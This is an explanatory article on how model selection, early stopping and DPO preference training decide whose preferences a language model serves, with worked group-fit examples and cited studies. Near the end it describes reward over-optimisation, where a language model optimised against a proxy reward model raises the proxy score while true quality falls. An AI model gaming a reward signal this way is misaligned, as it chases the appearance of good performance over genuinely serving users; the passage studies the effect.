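# Model selection and early stopping as choices about whose preferences count

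## How one model is chosen from many

Model selection is the step in machine learning where a developer picks one model from the many that training has produced. A training run adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, over thousands of small steps, and the developer can save a copy at any of them. Developers also repeat runs with different settings, so they end up with dozens or hundreds of candidates and usually keep one. In a related practice called early stopping, the developer ends a run once scores on held-out data stop improving, and this limits which candidates exist.

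When a task has agreed answers, the best candidate model is the one that gets the most right. But AI assistants learn partly from people's judgements about which of two responses is better, and people disagree. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), a study of how well language models' answers suit Arabic-speaking cultures, examined the 50 responses on which its raters differed most. In almost all of them, the raters who gave the lowest and highest marks had both written coherent reasons, but they were applying different and often incompatible standards. Different candidate models may suit different raters, so a developer who keeps only one favours some people over others, perhaps without noticing. This section is about which people a selection rule favours and which it should favour.

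### Training, validation and test data

Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes the whole field as depending on "one simple trick", which is splitting data into a training set and a test set. The developer fits the model to the training set and measures its performance on the test set. The split is necessary because a model can do well on its training data by learning chance patterns that don't hold in other data, which is called overfitting.

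Choosing among candidates requires a third portion of the data. If a developer scores a hundred equally good candidates on the same few hundred test cases, the top score will overstate that candidate's quality, because luck helped it win. According to Fleuret's lecture notes, *Proper evaluation protocols*, the standard remedy is a separate validation set for tuning (also called the development set). The test set then stays untouched until the choice is final. Researchers don't always follow this rule in practice. Fleuret points out that they have run millions of experiments on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, so the field has collectively been selecting models on its test data.

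Because the validation set is used to choose the model, people whose judgements are missing from it have no influence on the choice, even if the test set used afterwards includes many of them.

### Training loss, validation criterion and target metric

Choosing a model involves three scores that people often confuse. The *training loss* is the number that the training algorithm reduces step by step. The *validation criterion* is the score on validation data that the developer uses to rank candidates. The *target metric* measures what the developer ultimately wants, such as the share of correct answers.

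One formula could fill all three roles, but training needs a loss that changes smoothly with the parameters, because the algorithm uses the slope of the loss to adjust them. The share of right answers changes in jumps, so it has no useful slope. Classifiers therefore usually train on cross-entropy, which for each example is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the right answer.

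Cross-entropy can change while accuracy stays the same. Suppose a classifier gets 98 of 100 validation cases right, giving the right answer a probability of 0.90 in those 98 cases and 0.10 in the two it misses. Its average cross-entropy loss is 0.149. After further training, the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.0001. Accuracy is still 98%, and the loss on the 98 correct cases has fallen, but the two misses raise the average loss to 0.234. A developer who ranks the two models by loss would keep the earlier one, although they tie on accuracy. If both misses came from the same small group of people, the loss would reflect that predictions for that group had become worse, which accuracy doesn't measure.

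Language models show the same divergence on a larger scale. OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), reports that validation loss worsened after one epoch (one pass over the training data) while human ratings kept rising. In *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), which trained language models to act as question-answering agents, validation loss was lowest in the first epoch in 10 of 11 runs, but the checkpoint with the best task success always came from the third epoch or later.

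Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, examined 75 runs, most of them on mathematics problems. The best and worst saved copies within a run differed by a median of 3.5 percentage points in accuracy. Picking the copy with the lowest validation loss gave a result 0.76 points worse than keeping the last one. In an analysis of 60 mathematics runs, picking by the accuracy of generated answers did 0.71 points better than picking by loss, but only 0.01 points better than keeping the last copy (interval −0.33 to +0.35). So selection with a validation set of about 300 examples can fail to capture differences among candidates that are clear in hindsight.

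### Ranking checkpoints and ending the run

A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of a model's parameters at one point in training. Developers use the validation criterion to choose a checkpoint in two ways. In post-hoc selection, they train for a length fixed in advance and then keep the checkpoint with the best score. In early stopping, the criterion also determines when training ends. Training usually stops after a set number of consecutive evaluations, such as 20, without a new best score. This number is called the *patience*. Later checkpoints are never produced, so the developer keeps the best one up to that point.

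In the late 1990s, Prechelt's *Early Stopping* compared 14 stopping rules over 1,296 runs of small networks. Slower rules improved performance on new data by about 4% on average, but training took about four times as long.

In *Don't stop me now*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) separated the two uses of the criterion. They trained small networks on 26 tabular datasets and a standard deep network, ResNet-50, on two image collections, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. Each run used one of three training losses: cross-entropy, its variant PolyLoss, or C-Loss, which is less sensitive to outliers and wrong labels. They used three target metrics: accuracy, which counts every example equally; macro-F1, which averages the scores for each class so that a rare class counts as much as a common one; and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely predicted classes track true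 ones. For each target metric, they ranked checkpoints by each of the three losses and by the metric itself.

Every run went to its full length, up to 20,000 epochs on the tabular data, and the authors then worked out where a patience of 20 would have halted it. Both procedures thus faced the same sequence of checkpoints. The outcome measure was a relative gap:

gap = (best test score anywhere in the run − test score of the chosen checkpoint) / best test score anywhere in the run

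The table gives the 95th percentile of that gap for tabular networks trained on cross-entropy. Only the worst 5% of results had a larger gap.

| Target metric | Validation criterion | Gap, post-hoc selection | Gap, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Cross-entropy | 12.5% | 17.1% |
| Accuracy | Accuracy | 10.4% | 19.8% |
| Macro-F1 | Cross-entropy | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| Macro-F1 | Macro-F1 | 17.1% | 43.4% |
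| MCC | Cross-entropy | 16.5% | 18.5% |
| MCC | MCC | 10.7% | 32.4% |

When the model was chosen after a full run (post-hoc selection), ranking by the target metric beat ranking by cross-entropy every time. When the criterion also decided when to stop training, cross-entropy won every time. The most extreme case was image networks trained on C-Loss with macro-F1 as the target, where choosing by macro-F1 left a gap of 3.7% after a full run and 97.2% under early stopping. No single criterion was best throughout. C-Loss was often the best criterion for images, even for networks trained on a different loss. Matching the validation loss to the training loss helped under early stopping for macro-F1 and MCC on tabular data, but gave no consistent advantage in post-hoc selection.

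A plausible reason for the reversal is that a score based on counts of right and wrong answers can stay flat for 20 evaluations while the model is still improving, so the stopping rule ends training too early. Apicella and colleagues do not isolate that cause. Their experiments also do not include language models, use a single patience value and do not vary the size of the validation set separately. They measure both procedures against the best test score among thousands of epochs, which is partly luck that no rule could capture, but the reversal stands because the benchmark is the same for both. A developer who wants to rank checkpoints by how well they serve a small group has some reason to let the run finish first.

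### Training on preferences

A language model first learns to predict text, and developers then fine-tune it on example answers. Many developers then train it on preferences, using *comparisons* in which one person judges which of two responses to the same prompt is better.

To learn from comparisons, developers need an assumption about where they come from. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every response y to a prompt x a hidden score r(x, y). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state it as follows for two responses A and B:

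P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. A *reward model* is a model trained to predict these scores. If A is the response that the person preferred, training lowers the average of −log σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)) over all comparisons.

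The formula has one score function for everybody. Suppose that 70% of comparisons favour A. The best-fitting difference in scores is log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, whether every person picks A seven times in ten or seven people in ten always prefer A and the other three always prefer B. In the second case, the reward model always ranks the pair wrongly for three people in ten, and nobody can tell this from the fitted score. Somebody could still find out at the selection stage if the validation data record who made each comparison.

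With a reward model in hand, a developer can apply reinforcement learning, in which the language model produces responses and training shifts it towards those that score highly. Left to itself this process drifts towards odd responses on which the reward model is no longer accurate. Developers therefore hold the language model π close to a *reference model* π₀, normally the model from which preference training starts, and maximise

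average r(x, y) − β · KL(π, π₀)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the two models' response probabilities have moved apart and β sets the price of moving.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) dispenses with the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result: the model that maximises the expression above gives each response the probability π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) depends on the prompt alone. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

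r(x, y) = β · log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + β · log Z(x)

Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the awkward last term cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute straight from the language model's own probabilities, again with A as the preferred response:

DPO loss = −log σ( β · log[π(A|x)/π₀(A|x)] − β · log[π(B|x)/π₀(B|x)] )

The quantity inside the outer brackets is the *reward margin*, which measures how much more the trained model favours the preferred response over the rejected one than the reference model does. Developers often watch the margin, or the share of comparisons on which it is positive, to judge how a DPO run is going.

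Margin and accuracy can both be misleading. A margin is a difference, so it can grow while the probabilities of both responses fall. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) compared 16 DPO configurations on simulated customer-service tasks. One configuration improved results for airline, retail and banking requests, while another reduced the banking score to 0.01. An increase in the preferred responses' probability relative to the reference model identified good checkpoints better than margin or accuracy did.

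Accuracy can also hide differences in how candidates perform on other data when the validation set resembles the training set. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared separately trained reward models with the implicit scores of DPO models. On held-out data from the same source as the training data, the separate reward model was more accurate in only 52% of experiments. On data from other sources, it was more accurate in over 90%, and the DPO scores lost 3% in accuracy on average and 7% at most.

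### Where someone selects

Between the first comparison and the finished product, someone chooses at least the hyperparameters, the random seed, the reward model (if there is one), the checkpoint and the release candidate.

Hyperparameters are settings that the developer fixes before a run, such as the size of each training step, the value of β or the amount of data. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its open language models, documents these choices in unusual detail. In the DPO stage, the team varied the step size and the number of preference pairs. Scores on AlpacaEval, a test of chat responses, and on a set of logic puzzles rose until about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, then levelled off or fell. Scores on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition were still rising when the other two began to fall. No single stopping point suited all three, so the team chose one using its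 own suite of evaluations. The conflict was between tasks, since other AI models had supplied the preferences in these pairs, but the same problem would arise if the model fit different groups of people best at different points in training.

The random seed fixes the order of the data and other chance elements of a training run. *Tulu 3* (2024), an earlier report from the same institute, gives average scores of 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6 for three fine-tuning runs of its larger model that differed only in the seed. The team kept the best single run. Changing this arbitrary setting moved the average by up to 2.6 points, and it may move different groups' scores by different amounts.

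Developers often pick a reward model by its accuracy on a public benchmark of comparisons. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduced one such benchmark, concludes that high accuracy is necessary for good reinforcement learning but does not guarantee it. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that reward models with higher scores on the first RewardBench did not always yield better chat models. Developers may also choose among checkpoints of the reward model itself. *HelpSteer3* (2025) saved one every 10 steps in a 94-step run and kept the one from step 80, which had the lowest validation loss.

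Methods for choosing the language model's checkpoint range from a complete written rule to near improvisation. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) ranks checkpoints by the share of validation comparisons on which the preferred response has become more likely relative to the rejected one. It breaks ties first by the improvement in accuracy and then by the average margin. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) relied on the judgments of another AI system. Every 200 steps, Anthropic's Claude 2 compared the new checkpoint's responses with the previous one's on 253 validation examples. *StageWell* (2026), which presents a Chinese collection of emotional-support dialogues, held out no validation set for DPO. It tracked the training loss and an evaluation metric together, and gave the metric priority if the two diverged late in the run.

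Developers tend to use several signals to choose a release candidate. For the Instruct version of *Olmo 3*, the team ran reinforcement learning on two DPO models, one with the best average score and one that scored slightly lower but did better in "vibe tests", informal trials of the model's behaviour. It then ranked the resulting checkpoints by average score and broke ties by giving more weight to tests that do not reward long answers. A final round of vibe tests could still reveal unwanted behaviour.

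A developer who keeps only the highest-scoring model at each stage of training can discard the one that would have scored best at the end. According to *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025), the model that scores best after fine-tuning is usually not the best after reinforcement learning, because longer fine-tuning raises the first score but leaves less room for later improvement.

### Measuring fit by group

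None of the selection rules above asks whose comparisons a model gets right. Four terms make the question measurable.

*Group fit* is the share of a group's held-out comparisons that the model ranks as the group did. The *micro-average* weights every comparison equally, so groups that supply more data count for more. The *macro-average* weights every group equally. The *worst-group score* is the lowest group fit. These last three scores can rank the same checkpoints differently.

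Even a perfect model would fall well short of 100% group fit, because people do not always give the same answer twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that ten people who repeated 75 comparisons three days later chose the same side 68% of the time. If each person gives their settled answer with probability p on each occasion, independently, two answers match with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.68 when p is 0.8. A model that always predicted people's settled answers would then match about 80% of their choices. The sample is tiny and the estimate rough, but if the maximum is about 80%, a model with 70% fit is about 10 points below the best possible score, rather than 30.

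Fit to a small group is hard to measure precisely. If a group supplies 30 validation comparisons and the model's true fit to it is 70%, the measured fit has a standard error of about eight points, more than twice the spread that Chang and colleagues found between the best and worst checkpoints of a typical run. When two groups judge different prompts, a difference in fit may also come from the prompts. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which collected comparisons in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, therefore included prompts fixed in advance alongside those participants wrote, so that researchers could see how preferences vary on the same prompt.

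## How a selection rule gives weight to each group

Any validation criterion that averages over comparisons gives each group of people a weight, whether or not the developer has thought about groups. If w(g) is the weight of group g and the weights add up to 1, a checkpoint's score is

score = sum over groups of w(g) × group fit(g)

For the micro-average, w(g) is the group's share of the validation comparisons, and for the macro-average it is the same for every group. The worst-group score also fits the formula, with a weight of 1 for the group with the lowest fit and 0 for the others, so its weights can change between checkpoints.

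### Four checkpoints and two groups

In a hypothetical training run, a majority supplies 90% of the comparisons and a minority supplies 10%. The developer saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps and measures how well it fits each group, as a percentage.

| Checkpoint | Step | Majority fit | Minority fit | Micro-average | Macro-average | Worst-group score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 70 | 60 | 69.0 | 65.0 | 60 |
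| B | 2,000 | 76 | 58 | 74.2 | 67.0 | 58 |
| C | 3,000 | 75 | 66 | 74.1 | 70.5 | 66 |
| D | 4,000 | 71 | 69 | 70.8 | 70.0 | 69 |

A developer keeps B when ranking by the micro-average, C when ranking by the macro-average, and D when ranking by the worst-group score.

The best choice depends on the minority's weight. Moving from B to C lowers the majority's score by 1 point and raises the minority's by 8, so it raises the overall score only if the minority's weight exceeds 1/(1 + 8), or 11.1%. Moving from C to D lowers the majority's score by 4 points and raises the minority's by 3, so it raises the overall score only if the minority's weight exceeds 4/(4 + 3), or 57.1%. B is best for minority weights below 11.1%, C for weights between 11.1% and 57.1%, and D for higher weights. Both groups score higher with C or D than with A, so no weighting makes A the best choice.

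People with different ideas of fairness can choose the same checkpoint. Counting each minority comparison one and a half times gives the minority 14.3% of the total weight, and weighting the two groups equally gives it 50%, but both rules select C. Selecting D requires giving the minority more total weight than the majority, which is nine times its size.

A micro-average weights each group by its share of the validation comparisons, which may differ from its share of the people who use the model. If the minority had supplied 12% of the comparisons instead of 10%, C would have the higher micro-average (73.9 against 73.8). A rater who supplies 200 comparisons also has ten times the influence of one who supplies 20.

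A dataset gives the minority no weight on a contested question when several raters judge the same pair of responses and the publisher releases only the majority's verdict. Reweighting the data later cannot recover the dissenting votes. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) note in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that the vast majority of preference datasets either have a single rater per pair or contain only the combined verdict.

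Group fit also doesn't measure how much people care about each comparison, so a high micro-average doesn't prove that the average user is satisfied. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) similarly note that it isn't clear whether standard training methods such as DPO satisfy users with diverse preferences even on average.

The overall scores of B and C are also very close. With 2,000 validation comparisons, 1,800 of them from the majority, B gets 18 more majority comparisons right than C and 16 fewer minority comparisons, so it leads by two overall. If the two checkpoints rank a fifth of all comparisons differently, the standard error of that lead is about 20 comparisons. The minority's preference for C is clearer, because C leads by 16 minority comparisons with a standard error of about six. A developer who sees only the micro-average would be choosing between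 B and C almost at random, although the choice makes an eight-point difference to the minority.

The analysis so far assumes that all four checkpoints exist. If the developer uses early stopping with a patience of one evaluation, training stops at step 3,000, because the micro-average rises from 69.0 to 74.2 and then slips to 74.1. The developer keeps B and never produces D. Someone who later reviewed the saved checkpoints for fairness would find C, but would have no way of knowing that further training could have raised the minority's fit by three more points while lowering the majority's by four more.

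Stopping training based on the worst-group score gives a worse result here. That score falls from 60 at A to 58 at B, so training stops at step 2,000 and the developer keeps A, the one checkpoint that no weighting favours. A developer who chose this score to protect the minority would leave it at 60%, when continuing training for two more evaluations would have raised it to 69%. With a patience of two, training would have continued to D. Apicella and colleagues found the same problem with macro-F1 under early stopping.

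### Groups whose preferences depend on different features

The example assumes that the two groups' fits peak at different steps, and there are possible reasons for this in three small models of training. In the simplest, the groups care about different features of a response, such as brevity for the majority and a formal tone for the minority, and their preferences don't conflict. The language model has a separate parameter for each feature.

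Let each group's error be the distance between its parameter and the best value for that group, starting at 1. Training reduces the squared error averaged over all comparisons. Each parameter then moves at a speed proportional to the error that remains and to the group's share of the data, which gives

error remaining at time t = exp(−share × t)

At t = 3, the majority has 7% of its error left (exp(−2.7)), and the minority has 74% (exp(−0.3)). The minority doesn't reach 7% until t = 27.

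Longer training helps the minority here without hurting the majority, so their interests don't conflict. But the average error soon becomes a poor guide to whether training is still useful. It falls at a rate of 0.82 per unit of time at the start and only 0.009 at t = 6, when the minority still has 55% of its initial error. Training may stop at that point if the stopping rule requires a minimum gain or if noise in the validation score hides small gains.

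Real models also overfit, so the majority's held-out fit may start to decline while the minority's is still rising. This happens from B to D in the example.

There is evidence of such staggered peaks in language models, though for tasks and not for groups of people. *mSFT* (2026), which proposes a method for fine-tuning on a mixture of tasks, reports that the datasets in a mixture overfit at different times. One experiment trained a model on ten datasets of 1,800 examples each until the first one overfitted, then removed that dataset. The best stopping points for the other nine shifted significantly. A developer therefore can't safely reuse each group's best stopping time from one run after changing the mixture.

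Those ten datasets were the same size, so something other than size must also affect when a model learns each part of its data. One candidate is the strength of the relevant feature in the model's internal representation of a prompt. The small model would learn a feature ten times as fast if the feature's signal were ten times as strong. If a minority with 10% of the data had that stronger signal, the model would learn the minority's preferences at a rate of 0.1 × 10 = 1, compared with 0.9 for the majority's, and so would learn the minority's first.

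The order can also change partway through training. In *Bias in Motion*, Jain, Nobahari and Baratin (2024) derived how a simple linear classifier changes during training when each sub-population is modelled as a cloud of normally distributed points. Different properties of the sub-populations mattered at different times, so the classifier could favour one early on and another later. Experiments with deeper networks on image datasets, including photographs of faces, supported the analysis. The study covered classification and not preference training, but its result is a reason to doubt that a group's advantage at an early checkpoint will last.

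### Groups that want opposite answers

Training for longer can't satisfy everyone if people want opposite things. Suppose that 70% of the comparisons on one question favour response A and 30% favour response B. Let z be the model's log-odds for A, meaning the logarithm of the probability of A divided by the probability of B, and let the model start with no preference, at z = 0. With β set to 1, z is also the reward margin, and the average loss is

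loss = −0.7 log σ(z) − 0.3 log σ(−z)

Training moves z down the slope of this loss, at the rate

dz/dt = 0.7 × (1 − σ(z)) − 0.3 × σ(z) = 0.7 − σ(z)

The first term comes from the majority's comparisons and raises z, while the second comes from the minority's and lowers it. At z = 0 their sizes are 0.35 and 0.15, so z rises. The first term then shrinks and the second grows until both equal 0.21 at z = log(7/3), or about 0.85. *No Preference Left Behind* (Yao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) describes this offsetting of opposed comparisons and reports measured minority margins that stayed negative during training.

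The majority wins this question once z is above 0, which happens at the first step. Its fit is then 100% and the minority's is 0%, whichever step training stops at.

The stopping time still affects how often the model gives each answer. If users see responses drawn at random according to the model's probabilities, and A and B are the only options, the finished model gives A 70% of the time and B 30%. That match with the vote depends on β being 1. Chen and colleagues prove a general formula for the end point of training, when the data contain the true vote shares:

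odds of A at the end = odds of A in the reference model × (share preferring A / share preferring B)^(1/β)

With a neutral reference model and β = 0.1, the final odds of A are (7/3)^10, or about 4,800 to 1, so a 70% majority gets its answer almost every time. Stopping early would leave the minority's answer more common than if training continued, but group fit would be exactly the same.

### A starting model that already takes a side

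The starting model usually isn't neutral between the two answers. Suppose it gives A, the majority's answer, a probability of only 27% (z = −1). Under the same rule, dz/dt = 0.7 − σ(z), which has no term tying the model to its starting point, z reaches 0 at about t = 3.3, and A then becomes the more likely answer. If the developer stops training before that, the minority's answer is still more likely, although 70% of the comparisons favoured A.

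An accuracy-based stopping rule could easily cause this. The model ranks 30% of the comparisons correctly before z crosses 0 and 70% afterwards. With an evaluation at every whole unit of time and a patience of three, the developer would see 30% at t = 0, 1, 2 and 3 and end the run just before the jump, even though the validation loss had been falling throughout. On a large validation set, the jumps would happen at different times and partly smooth out, but accuracy for a small group with few contested questions could still stay flat for long stretches.

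If the dataset contains only the majority's verdict, nothing pushes z down, so it rises at the rate 1 − σ(z). It crosses 0 at about t = 1.6, half the time it takes when the minority's verdict is included, and keeps rising.

DPO does have a term for the reference model, and this gives the starting lean more staying power. Its loss depends on the change in log-odds since the start, multiplied by β, so for a reference model at z = −1 the rate becomes

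dz/dt = β × [0.7 − σ(β × (z + 1))]

and the end point, by Chen and colleagues' formula, is −1 + 0.85/β. The table shows three values of β, for the same 70/30 split and the same step size.

| β | Final log-odds of A | Final probability of A | Time at which A becomes more likely than B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.5 | 99.9% | 53 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 67% | 16 |
| 1 | −0.15 | 46% | never |

When β is below about 0.85, the majority can win, depending on when the developer stops training. At higher values, the minority's answer survives however long training runs.

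Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove the general condition in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*. The model that best balances reward against closeness to the reference model ranks a pair as people do only if the reference model's log-odds for the preferred response are above −(difference in reward)/β. Otherwise, DPO can keep reducing its loss while the model still favours the response that people rejected. They call the region between the reference model's log-odds and zero an "undesirable solution space", and note that training slows as the log-odds approach zero. They also conclude that DPO and reinforcement learning optimise different objectives when the condition fails. That seems too strong if the data contain the true vote shares, since Chen and colleagues' formula gives both methods the same end point, on the same side of zero.

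Whether that region is undesirable depends on whose preference the label records. If everyone prefers A, a model that still favours B has failed to learn. But if 30% of people prefer B, the same model serves that minority rather than the majority. Yang and colleagues propose adding constraints that make the preferred response end up more likely. If the labels record majority verdicts, those constraints would favour the majority's response on every contested question, including those where the reference model favoured the minority's.

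The choice of metric can hide all this. In the DPO version, the reward margin for A is positive from the first step, because A is more likely relative to the other response than it was under the reference model. A developer who measures group fit by the sign of the margin would record 100% for the majority and 0% for the minority. Comparing the two responses' probabilities at the same checkpoint would instead give 0% for the majority and 100% for the minority until z crosses 0. Chen and colleagues call the first measure reward accuracy and the second ranking accuracy. They consider ranking accuracy more important in practice, since a deployed model's responses depend on its own probabilities, not on how far those have moved from the reference model's. That argument seems right for measuring whom a model serves, although they do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of overall quality.

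### How often training overturns the reference model

Chen and colleagues' experiments suggest that a model trained with DPO often keeps the reference model's lean. They trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, with three random seeds for each model, and tracked which pairs changed order. In the run they describe most fully, on Pythia 2.8B, the validation loss reached its minimum when the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs the reference model had ranked wrongly. Most of the growth in margins came from pairs that the model had already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the validation loss had begun to rise, so a developer who stopped at the minimum would have kept nearly all of the reference model's rankings.

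A theorem in the same paper explains why. Let c be the logarithm of how many times more likely the rejected response is than the preferred one under the reference model. The trained model ranks the pair correctly only when the pair's DPO loss is at most −log σ(βc). Every pair starts with a loss of 0.693. With β = 0.1, the loss has to fall only to 0.644 if c = 1, but to 0.127 if c = 20. Long responses can make c that large because log-probabilities add up over every word. The pairs that Chen and colleagues found hardest to learn were indeed much longer than the easy ones.

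A developer who trains for longer so that the model adopts a group's rankings may end up with worse responses for everybody. Chen and colleagues also measured the win rate, which is how often an AI judge preferred the model's responses to a baseline's. In Pythia 2.8B, win rate and ranking accuracy rose together early in training, but later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising.

These experiments used one dataset and models that are now old and small, and they tracked training pairs without regard to which group had judged them. They do support the mechanism in the small model, in which stopping at the best validation loss preserves what the reference model already favoured.

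Early stopping favours groups whose preferences the model learns first and groups whose preferences the reference model already matches. A majority of the people whose comparisons the developer collects has an advantage in the first respect because it supplies more data. But the model may learn a minority's preferences sooner if their signal is strong and distinctive, and the reference model may already match a minority's preferences better than the majority's. Finding out which groups a stopping rule favours therefore requires measuring how well the reference model, as well as the later checkpoints, fits each group's preferences.

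Theory can't yet replace that measurement. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) analyses when to stop fine-tuning a pretrained model, but its experiments rely on held-out data because nobody can compute the theoretically best stopping time in practice.

### DPO after a limited number of steps

Much of machine learning theory describes models trained almost to perfection, but developers usually run DPO for a short time. Im and Li (2025) study these short runs in *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?*, first released as *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO* (2024). They follow each comparison's reward margin through training and ask when all the margins become positive.

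For comparison j, with margin r(j), the 2024 version derives the equation

τ × dr(j)/dt = (β²/N) × sum over i of σ(−r(i)) × S(i, j) × E(i, j)

Here N is the number of training comparisons and τ sets the speed of training. The factor σ(−r(i)) shrinks as the model learns comparison i, so comparisons it has learned have less influence. S(i, j) measures whether two comparisons reward the same response. It is 2 if they have the same preferred and rejected responses, 0 if all four responses are different, and −2 if one comparison reverses the other. E(i, j) measures how similar the model's internal representations of the two prompts are.

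The cases above follow from the equation. If two groups' prompts have unrelated representations, or their responses don't overlap, neither group affects the other, and how fast a group's margin grows depends on its share of the data. If two groups judge the same prompt in opposite ways, S between them is −2. With a 70/30 split, the sum is then proportional to 0.7 − σ(r), which is the rate in the direct-conflict case.

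To prove guarantees, Im and Li assume that the data contain K concepts, such as personality traits, political views or moral beliefs. Each concept has two clusters of prompts, one that fits the concept and one that contradicts it, with Q comparisons in each cluster. Their first theorem says that, with high probability, every training comparison has a margin between 0.027 and 1.10 at time

t = K × τ × log 3 / (5β²)

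All the margins then have the correct sign, though one may be 40 times as large as another. The time is proportional to the number of concepts, K, so sixteen concepts take sixteen times as long as one. A developer who adds data from more groups but keeps the same number of steps should expect a smaller margin for each group.

A second theorem covers new comparisons from the same distribution. In the 2024 version's simplified form, the share that the model gets wrong is at most

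2K × Q² × exp(−Q^(1/4)/6)

The bound grows in proportion to the number of concepts and eventually shrinks as each cluster gets more data. More diverse values therefore require more data about each value as well as more data in total. The simplified formula is too loose for planning, since even with one concept it stays above 100% until Q reaches several billion. The 2024 paper's appendix gives a tighter bound.

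Im and Li tested the predicted slowdown on Anthropic's persona dataset, which has 500 statements that fit each persona and 500 that don't. The model has to answer whether it would say each one. They trained all the parameters of Llama 2 7B on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 personas. Margins grew more slowly with more personas, on both training and held-out statements. When they subtracted what the model's representations of ten personas had in common, the remaining directions were nearly at right angles to each other, as the theory assumes.

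The theorems do not show that DPO serves minorities badly, because their assumptions remove the usual reasons it might. Every concept has the same amount of data, so there is no majority. The concepts point in unrelated directions, and no two share the same pair of responses, which rules out direct conflict. The proofs also cover only one-word responses and training of the model's last layer. Im and Li extend the equation to longer responses, which adds interaction terms, but they don't prove a comparable guarantee for that case.

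Their definition of a correct prediction is also lenient, since it requires only a positive margin relative to the reference model. At the point in training described by the first theorem, no training margin exceeds log 3, so the log-odds of a preferred response have risen by at most log 3/β, which is about 11 when β is 0.1. If the reference model made the rejected response more than about 59,000 times as likely as the preferred one, the trained model still gives the rejected response a higher probability, even though the comparison counts as learned.

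## The case for choosing by average performance

The usual validation criterion is the micro-average, in which every comparison counts equally. If a developer draws the validation comparisons at random from the situations in which people will use the model, the share that a checkpoint ranks correctly estimates its chance of ranking the next one correctly, whoever makes it. A developer who knows nothing about the next user therefore has good reason to keep the checkpoint with the highest micro-average.

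The micro-average also needs no group labels. To compute a macro-average or a worst-group score, the developer has to collect personal information about raters, such as their religion or income, and decide which divisions between people matter. That decision affects the result. If the developer splits a majority into two groups, the minority's weight in the macro-average falls from a half to a third, although nobody's preferences have changed.

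When comparisons are independent and equally noisy, the micro-average, which weights them all equally, has the smallest standard error of any weighting. For a model that agrees with 75% of each group's comparisons, on a validation set of 1,800 majority and 200 minority comparisons, the standard error is 0.97 points for the micro-average and 1.61 for the macro-average. The macro-average is therefore as noisy as a micro-average of only 720 comparisons. This extra noise matters when the best and worst checkpoints of a run typically differ by 3.5 points, as Chang and colleagues found.

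### Harsanyi's argument

Precision only helps if the micro-average is the right thing to estimate. The main moral argument for averages comes from utilitarianism, and its best-known formal version is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It has three premises:

- Each person's preferences between risky prospects satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, so the person acts as if maximising the average of some utility over the possible outcomes.
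- Society's ranking of the prospects satisfies the same axioms.
- If everyone is indifferent between two prospects, society is too.

It follows that society ranks options by a weighted sum of individual utilities. Equal weights also require assuming that utilities are comparable between people and that the ranking doesn't depend on who has which utility. Harsanyi also offered a more intuitive argument, in which someone chooses as if they had an equal chance of being anyone. If they maximised expected utility, they would choose the checkpoint with the highest average utility, accepting the risk of belonging to the group it serves badly.

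Critics mostly attack the second premise. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that if two people have equal claims to something only one can have, tossing a coin seems fairer than simply giving it to one of them, but under Harsanyi's premises the coin toss is no better.

Even if every premise is true, the argument supports only averaging utilities, whereas the micro-average counts correct rankings. The micro-average matches average utility only if a correct ranking is worth about the same to everyone and people supply comparisons in proportion to how much they use the model.

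### Why training has to stop

A developer also needs some score to decide when to stop training, because a language model trained too long against a reward model drifts towards responses that earn high rewards without being better. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the authors trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on up to 90,000 of them. They then optimised language models against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n responses and the proxy picks one. The proxy's score kept rising, while the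 gold score rose, peaked and fell. Two formulas fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

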